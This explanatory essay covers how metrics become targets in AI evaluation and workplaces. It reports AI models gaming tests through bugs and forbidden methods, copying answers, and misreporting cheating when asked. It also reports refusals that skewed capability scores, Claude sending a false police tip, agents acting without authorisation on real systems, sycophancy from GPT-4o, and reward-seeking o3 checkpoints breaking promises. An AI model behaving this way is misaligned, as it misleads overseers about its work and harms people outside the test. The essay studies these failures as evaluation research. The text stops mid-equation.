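The best solution is to repair the 17 tasks and run them again. If the other results stand, the new score will be between 58% and 75%. If the agent passes four of the 12 and three of the five, it scores 65%. Even then, a sample of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points.

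METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, faced a more extreme version of this choice when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the uncertainty ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours.

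METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Without a record of how the model passed each task, METR would have had only the 270-hour figure and no way to tell that anything was wrong with it.

### What people found when they read the transcripts

The evidence suggests that taking a standard percentage off every score would not correct for unintended passes, because their rate varies so much from one benchmark to another.

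CAISI used a language model to search its old transcripts for shortcuts, then had people confirm each successful one. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five (1%) by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug, and o3 passed two (0.4%) by reading a later version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, NIST reports three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online. On CAISI's 15-task version of CVE-Bench, several models bypassed the intended flaw, often on the same few tasks. Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones.

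Shao and colleagues found a far higher rate on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 passed 494 of 960 attempts. An automated review flagged 331 of those passes (67%), mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Counting the flagged passes as failures lowers the pass rate from 51% to 17%. In a comparison on the same tasks, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403.

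If an agent copies an answer from a paper, its success isn't evidence that it can work out the answer for itself. Looking things up may still be within the rules, and an agent that finds the right paper may be very useful to a chemist.

The same review covered 2,385 runs from a range of agent benchmarks and flagged nothing in 820 runs from five test sets. Four of those five were internal, so outsiders can't easily check them. For several other benchmarks, the researchers had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so the rates of flagged runs don't apply to those benchmarks as a whole.

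Transcripts also show failures that have little to do with ability. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to analyse 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but an evaluator could estimate how often they did by rerunning the tasks without them.

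Refusals are a particular problem for safety claims because they can make a model look less capable than it is. Dubois and colleagues investigated a surprisingly low score on hacking tasks and found that the model had sometimes declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous. The score partly reflected what the model was willing to do, so someone who read it as a limit on the model's ability could badly underestimate a version trained to refuse less. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study of 6,390 transcripts, also reports refusals, as well as faulty tools.

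Sometimes a review invalidates a whole set of results. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in a benchmark's official code gave agents worked examples from the benchmark. They had already paid for the runs but had to exclude that scaffold from their analysis.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading its logs. AISI asked models this in its cybersecurity evaluations, which covered five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Every model attempted something outside the rules in at least some runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit this when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

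The models' written reasoning didn't reliably show what they did, either. They often left the forbidden action out of it, and sometimes they considered whether the action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The reasoning is still worth keeping, but an evaluator also needs the list of actions.

AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Cheating attempts that fail or that reviewers catch don't necessarily affect claims about an agent's ability, but they do matter for judging whether people can trust the agent with access to their systems.

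### Automated graders and their mistakes

The transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60 working years to read them. Running them through GPT-5 once would cost about $3,100 at the price Kapoor and colleagues give, compared with the $40,000 it cost to produce them.

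Evaluators use language models as graders. The grader receives a transcript and instructions, then returns a verdict and usually a reason. Some graders decide whether the agent succeeded, while others look for one kind of behaviour, such as refusing a task or searching for the answer.

Simple text searches are cheaper but miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed refusals phrased in other ways. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four defined categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Its labels matched the human labels in 99% of the 400 transcripts checked. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project wrote the human labels.

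CAISI's graders became more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution and whether the agent had passed. CAISI also gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring graders to quote the relevant part of the transcript, because they sometimes report things that aren't in it.

Graders tend to overrate agents that sound successful. Quinn and colleagues tested this with customer-service tasks in which software could check the real outcome. A grader with general instructions passed 17.3% of the failed runs. With instructions developed using runs with known outcomes, it passed 11.5%. That is a reduction of a third, a difference of three runs, although they describe the new rate as roughly half the old one. They also used one small model as both agent and grader, so the error rates may be quite different with a stronger grader.

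An evaluator can measure a grader's errors by having people label a random sample. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 runs, passing 600 and failing 400. People check 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find that 90 of the passes were real, and that five of the failures had actually succeeded. The estimated number of successes is

600 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.05 = 560

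The real success rate is therefore about 56%, with a margin of error of about four points, compared with the grader's 60%. Checking only the passes would have given 540 successes and missed the 20 that the grader had marked as failures.

Ten per cent of the grader's passes are wrong. This figure is easy to confuse with the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that the grader passed, which is 60 out of 440, or about 14%.

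Shao and colleagues checked their review against 53 human-labelled transcripts. It missed nine of the 38 runs that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 that had worked out the answer. If those transcripts are typical, the true rate of copying on Frontier Science is probably higher than 67%. On a different benchmark, the review matched all 21 human labels, but a grader that was wrong 13% of the time would also match all 21 about once in 20 tries.

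A calibration applies only to the grader and the kind of agent that people checked. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as graders, found that the choice mattered, and used one throughout to keep its measurements comparable. If an evaluator switches to a newer grader, a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the agent. Evaluators who keep the human labels can test the new grader on the old sample with little extra work, but they need new labels for a new kind of agent.

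### Recorded but not noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating it might have information about the case.

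Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Two days later, Anthropic described the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites.

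Anthropic must have kept a fairly good record, because it could later identify the model, the date and the task. But the record couldn't help the police until somebody read it. A delay of 81 days might do no harm for an ordinary benchmark score, since the evaluator can correct it, but a late correction can't undo the effects of a false tip on a murder investigation.

An earlier case took even longer to surface. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model had taken unauthorised action during a cybersecurity exercise in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It says Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in these incidents, so concealment doesn't explain the delay. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of those transcripts would leave people about 48,000 false alarms to read.

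An evaluator needs to decide which events should alert someone immediately and which can wait for review. Immediate alerts make most sense for actions that affect the world outside the test, such as sending a message, submitting a form or connecting to an unapproved computer. In a well-isolated test, these should be rare enough for a person to look at every one.

Ordinary security tools can provide some alerts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July because unusual amounts of data were leaving its research systems. An evaluator who kept only transcripts would not have known until someone read them.

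Blocking the action is better still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes software that looks for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This software might not have caught the false tip, because the task included visiting live websites. A rule against submitting any form on a live site would have caught it, but the rule has to be in the software. In another incident that Anderson reports, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

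### Storage, privacy and secret test questions

Text takes up little space. The leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens would fit in about 10 gigabytes. Saving a full copy of each agent's computer at the end of all 21,730 runs would take almost 22 terabytes, assuming one gigabyte per copy. Evaluators can usually save just the files that changed, along with a way to rebuild the starting environment. As with security logs, paying for more detail is worthwhile only if it could change a decision.

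Transcripts can contain private information, especially if the evaluation uses real conversations or live websites. Dubois and colleagues recommend removing it when preparing the logs for analysis. An evaluator should do this carefully, because the private information may be the evidence. If an agent posts a customer's card number online and someone deletes every card number from the transcript, a reviewer may no longer see what went wrong. Replacing the number with a label such as "customer's card number" protects the customer and still shows the reviewer what the agent posted.

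Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find mistakes. Public SWE-bench transcripts, for example, let people check afterward whether agents had read later fixes in the software's history. But publishing can also reveal the test questions and answers, which future models may then train on or find online. NIST suggests publishing a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. If even that is impossible, an evaluator can publish the settings and explain how people reviewed the transcripts.

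### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets some minimum requirements, mostly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically while people use them. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including test logs and signed, dated test reports, for ten years after putting the system on the market.

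These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document their testing and its results. Developers of models powerful enough for the Act to class as a systemic risk must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

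The Act does not say exactly what a transcript must contain. A developer could probably satisfy it with a dated report of 70 passes out of 100 and a list of verdicts, but no one could find the 12 unintended passes from those records.

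## When logged AI data became targets

Evaluators keep transcripts and scores mainly to check claims later. AI developers and employers have also turned such data into targets, including ChatGPT users' ratings, votes on a public leaderboard, automated graders' verdicts and counts of programmers' work. The numbers mostly went up, but the effects on the underlying goals varied and in some cases are unknown.

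### Thumbs up for flattery

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after using these clicks as an additional reward in its training. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

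A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only whether a user liked one answer when they read it. A user who asks whether to quit their job to start a risky business may prefer an answer that calls the plan brilliant to one that is frank about the risks, and discover a year later that the frank answer was better.

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and gives each a relative weight. Adding a signal therefore reduces the influence of the old ones. OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

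Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreeable answers give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is the weighted average:

| Weight on signals that favour agreeable answers | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

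Two changes that each move 20% of the weight to such signals look safe when tested separately, because the frank answer still scores higher, but together they make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

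OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

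OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data as the new reward. If the model had learned in training to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, it would get them in the test too. Flattery could also have improved its results on the other measures, which were users' preferences between two answers and how they used the product.

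The best warning came from the experts who talk to each new OpenAI model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, though nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The doubts were a good reason to read more of the model's answers first, but the choice was understandable, since a company that held back every update somebody found odd would release very little.

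OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of the faulty version could have affected many of them. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the harm or say how much the ratings had risen.

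In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised several changes to its release process:

- adding sycophancy evaluations
- treating problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good
- giving more weight to hands-on testing
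- letting some users volunteer to try a model early
- announcing even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The promise to block releases seems the most useful, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the goal than a click, but it takes months to measure, and some people stay happy with flattery for years.

### The best of 27 models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should beat it about 64% of the time.

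The leaderboard has greatly influenced the press and the AI industry, so developers have good reason to treat a high position as a target. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million contests and found that the site had let a few developers test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private models shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

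To find out how much luck this involves, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But publishing only the higher score tends to overstate the model's ability. If those are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

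Private models are rarely identical. The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap is probably a real difference in quality. As with the 100 model variants described earlier, choosing the top score tends to produce a better model but overstate how good it is. The public might not get the better model, because the site did not guarantee that developers offered customers the leaderboard version.

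Developers can also train for the test. Companies see what Arena users ask in each contest their models enter. Google's models received about 19% of this data and OpenAI's about 20%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared about 30%. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix, keeping the total amount of training the same. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

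A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard without making a model much better at anything else. The improvement still has some value, since real people asked the questions and presumably wanted good answers. But someone who needs a model to summarise contracts would learn less from the ranking than they might expect.

Researchers discovered the problem after Cohere, which employs several of them, noticed that the site showed one of its models less often than its rivals'. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were testing models privately. They then collected thousands of contests and worked out which companies the unnamed models belonged to. Cohere has an interest in the result, which the paper discloses, but this does not change the statistical problem.

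Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private models, and limiting each company to perhaps three private models at a time. Publishing every score matters more, because a reader who could see all 27 of Meta's scores would know to expect less from the top-scoring model.

### Contamination, and Hardt's reply

Contamination means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is particularly exposed because the software bugs it uses come from public projects whose developers have since published the fixes. CAISI could catch o3 reading later versions of the code because the model opened the files during the test. If a model had memorised a fix in training, the transcript would show only that it solved the bug remarkably quickly.

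The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The article gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, a US defence agency's speech recognition test showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and this result helped cause a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification test, and set off the boom in deep learning.

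These examples support Hardt's view that a flawed benchmark can still help a field progress. One reason is that inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If practice on similar questions adds ten points to every model's score, the best model still comes first. The ranking goes wrong when some models have had more practice than others, or when only some companies can choose which score to publish.

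In 2024, Hardt and two colleagues proposed training every model on the same relevant material just before the test, to equalise practice. An evaluator can do this with open-weight models but needs the developer's cooperation for other models. The extra training would not stop a company from hiding its worse results. Benchmarks are probably repairable in Hardt's sense, but each repair addresses only one of the ways developers can raise their scores.

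### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, the grade is a target from the start. Besides over-optimising, as described earlier, a model may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, instead of learning to do what its developer wants. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

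Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed:

1. They used a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party (users, for example) prefers the opposite.
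2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far each followed the grader.

Most of the preferences concerned programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Neither is more correct than the other, so a model that switches between them depending on which it believes the grader prefers is probably trying to please the grader.

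The documents need to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing as that party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leaders must want it too. The preferences were kept out of the prompt, although including them would have been simpler, because capable models can recognise that as a test. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

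Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to break an explicit promise to finish the job. It broke the promise this often:

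| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise in most runs before it read any documents. The rate stayed about the same when it read that the grader rewarded finishing, but fell to nearly zero when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. Whether it kept the promise therefore depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. A developer who tested it only in situations where honesty obviously earned a high score would rarely see it break the promise, and could be falsely reassured.

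OpenAI had not given these versions of o3 any safety training, so the figures do not show how the released o3 would behave. They also come from one family of models, and the promise experiment used only one kind of task. The researchers did find a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning to cheat seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

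*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that a first attempt to replicate the effect in another model failed. The attempt, a project for an AI safety course, used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One person's course project doesn't refute the o3 results, since the two models were trained differently, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking.

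Developers may respond to such behaviour by penalising the model whenever a monitor (software that checks for misconduct) detects it. This training can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the misconduct.

### Why variety might make it worse

Training a model in many different environments should make shortcuts that work in only one of them less useful. It may also favour the habit of working out what a grader wants, because that helps in nearly all of them.

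Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a shortcut that works only there has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the shortcut has only ten. Reasoning about what the grader checks could earn rewards in all 1,000 attempts either way. This example leaves out a lot, including how often the model initially tries each approach.

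*Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a mathematical toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if the system rarely thinks about reward at first. The rarer these thoughts are initially, the more variety this takes, with each tenfold drop in their initial frequency multiplying the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

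Doing the task properly also works across many environments, so training on varied environments does not favour reward-seeking over honest work unless the graders make mistakes or reward-seeking is easier to learn. Narrow training is not a good alternative, because it encourages narrow shortcuts. However, variety alone may not remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded will score well in the new environments too, so training will not penalise it.

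### Twice as many pull requests

Employers have also turned AI data into targets. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed its engineers that the goal was to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer per month. It already recorded these, so the target needed no new data.

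In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) did not rise.

The easiest way to game this target would be to split each change in two, so He and colleagues looked for signs of that. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

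The timing is also evidence against gaming. The numbers barely moved just after the email, when they should have jumped if people had been responding to the target itself. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more.

It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose AI use did not change in the same months, and found an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the growth happened across all developers at once, and could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. The gain in older repositories was small and could have been due to chance.

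### Who read the code?

The target did not count review, in which a colleague checks a pull request before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

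The absolute numbers are more worrying than the percentages. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310, and the number that no person had reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers could not keep up, although the number of pull requests with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65.

This resembles the case of the analyst who is paid to close tickets, except that nobody has shown that neglecting the other work did any harm here. Reverts are a sensible measure to watch alongside pull requests, because careless changes should lead to more reverts. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Counting reverts also misses faults that developers repair in other ways, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but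 that they cannot rule out some harm.

### Counting tokens

Some companies have made AI use a target in itself. According to news reports cited by He and colleagues, Shopify told all employees that using AI effectively was a basic expectation, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. In 2026, some companies also began ranking staff by how many tokens they used.

The study of the software company links heavier AI use to larger gains in output, but this may not justify such a ranking. Among developers who adopted AI, the quarter who used it most roughly tripled their output of pull requests. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. The researchers warn that heavy use may be a result of high productivity as much as a cause, since a developer with a lot to build will use more tokens. Pushing other developers to use more tokens may therefore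 not raise their output.

Tokens are also easy to use up. An employee who wants to climb the ranking can leave an agent running overnight on a pointless task, or ask it to reread the codebase before every small change. Inflating the number of merged pull requests is harder, because a person or a program has to approve each one.

Spending on AI tools can grow quickly even when nobody is trying to inflate it. At the company in the study, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period, so the company was spending roughly 12 times as much on the tool per pull request. That may still have been worthwhile, since an engineer's time costs far more than $856 a month. A company needs token records to work this out, but ranking people by tokens would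 reward them for spending more on the same work.

### From code to releases

A merged pull request may not lead to anything a customer values. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

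The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues can show that developers at one company produced more accepted changes, and that these were not just smaller pieces of the same work, but they cannot show whether customers wanted the changes. The company may have built twice as many useful features, or it may have built many features that nobody uses.

A release is closer to the customer, because someone has decided the software is ready for other people. So the gap between the 180% rise in activity and the 30% rise in releases suggests that much of the extra activity was not reaching users, perhaps because people still had to review, test and combine the code. But releases vary greatly in size. If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, there is about 2.2 times as much activity per release. You can't tell from a count of releases whether the extra activity was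 wasted or each release contains twice as many improvements.

Downloads are closer still, but they depend on marketing and competition, and a better version of a program may please existing users without attracting new ones. If a company made releases its target, developers could publish each small fix separately. To find out whether the extra code was worth having, the company would have to ask what customers can now do that they couldn't before, and how much they would pay for it.

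## Setting a target and noticing when it stops measuring

Most of the work in setting a good target comes before anyone's pay or a model's training depends on the number. Before asking its engineers for twice as many pull requests, the software company could have worked out that reviewers might fall behind and decided how much unreviewed code to accept.

### A procedure for setting a target

1. State the goal in words, without mentioning the measure.
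2. Predict the cheapest bad way to meet the target.
3. Add a paired measure that would worsen if people met the target that way.
4. Keep another measure out of all rewards and training.
5. Limit the pressure.
6. Schedule audits.
7. Write down in advance what would end the target's use.

Suppose alerts in a SOC wait too long, so the manager wants to cut the median time from opening a ticket to closing it, now 40 minutes. Closing time is a risky target for the reasons the NCSC gives, but many managers inherit one like it.

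The goal might be "an analyst examines every alert properly, and soon enough to stop an intruder". Closing time measures only the "soon enough" part. To check whether the wording is clear, the manager can give two experienced analysts the same 20 closed tickets and ask which ones met the goal. If they often disagree, the team should agree on what it wants before choosing a number. Manheim warns that when committee members want different things, there may be no measure that tracks all their goals.

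He calls the next step pre-gaming. Analysts will be better at it than the manager, because they know the ticketing software. They might suggest that someone could game the target by closing tickets unread, marking them "waiting for user" to stop the clock, or splitting one long case into several short tickets. The manager can prevent the second trick by letting the clock run while a ticket is waiting for the user. Prescribing every step of an investigation would go too far, because analysts need some freedom to choose checks that suit the case.

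The paired measure could be the share of closures that a reviewer agrees with. To test it, someone can close 20 old tickets without reading them and include them in an audit without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer accepts them all, the paired measure doesn't detect careless closures. The manager should require a minimum on each measure instead of adding them together, much as the US logging scale takes the lowest element.

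Analysts now have an incentive to game the paired measure too. They may learn what reviewers like to see and write longer notes. The manager therefore also needs a held-out measure with no bonus attached, such as the share of unannounced simulated attacks that the team finds within a day.

To limit the pressure, the manager can pay a small bonus for a median below 30 minutes and nothing extra for going lower. The manager can try this on one shift first and compare it with the other shifts.

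The last step might produce a rule like this: "We will suspend the bonus if reviewers accept fewer than 93% of 300 audited closures, or if the share of simulated attacks found falls in two consecutive exercises." Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the target should apply the rule.

### What the remedies cost

No single remedy fixes all four kinds of failure. Regressional failure comes from luck, extremal failure from values outside the familiar range, causal failure from raising the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, and adversarial failure from someone with other aims.

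| Remedy | Helps most with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Regressional and causal | Harder to understand, and each new measure needs its own checks |
| Caps and thresholds | Extremal | No reason to improve beyond the line |
| Randomisation | Adversarial | Equal work can earn unequal rewards |
| Secrecy | Adversarial | People can't check or challenge their scores |
| Later specification | Adversarial | Slow feedback and room for favouritism |
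| Human judgement | Causal and adversarial | Time, flattery and office politics |

Using several measures reduces the effect of luck if their errors are independent. In the earlier example of the 100 model variants, averaging two independent tests would raise a variant's expected ability from half of its score to two thirds. Using several measures also makes people less likely to neglect what would otherwise go unmeasured. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a rough measure of the other subjects eases the pressure to drop them. But more exams don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way.

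Caps help when the most extreme scores are the least trustworthy. In the earlier example of the recording fault, the variant with the highest score was almost certainly faulty. If the company instead picked at random from the top 1%, it would get a faulty variant about one time in ten, and the average ability of its picks would be about 2.4. Like stopping a training run early, this gives up some possible gain. People may also treat a cap as a target. Manheim repeats an example about limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to get their crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now be more tired than before.

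Randomisation makes gaming less profitable. If a manager announces six measures and draws their weights by lot at the end of the year, an analyst gains less by inflating any one of them. However, the draw might give two analysts different bonuses for the same work, which they would reasonably resent. Random audits are easier to accept, because chance decides only whose work gets checked.

Keeping a measure secret works best when people understand the goal well. Pupils who know the syllabus but not the exam questions have good reason to learn the syllabus. People tend to discover the measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so schools write new questions each year. A capable AI model may also learn what a hidden grader rewards.

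The more serious objection is that secrecy conflicts with fairness and accountability. An analyst who loses a bonus because of a secret number can't tell whether the number was right, and a manager could choose whichever measure favours a friend. Public bodies may have a legal duty to explain their decisions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the goal, the types of evidence and the appeals process, and keep secret only which tickets will be audited and the test dates until afterwards. These objections don't apply to intruders, who have no right to know what the SOC monitors.

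Later specification means choosing the measure after people have done the work. They can't aim at a number that nobody has chosen yet, but the manager can pick one that justifies a decision already made. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party make the choice, and limiting it to dropping or reweighting items on a list published beforehand. Feedback still arrives too late to help anyone improve during the year.

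People can judge things that a number leaves out. Programmers who rate one another's work will notice code that was written quickly but sloppily. They may also reward whoever is friendly or looks busy, and if they compete for a fixed pot of money, they have a reason to mark each other down. It is probably safer to use ratings to decide whose work to look at than to set pay.

### How many tickets to audit

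An audit should judge the investigation as well as the conclusion. A closure should count as wrong if a careful reviewer with the same evidence would have kept the ticket open.

Suppose 5% of closures are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen closure is sound is 0.95, and the chance that all n in a sample are sound is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong closure, the manager needs

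0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

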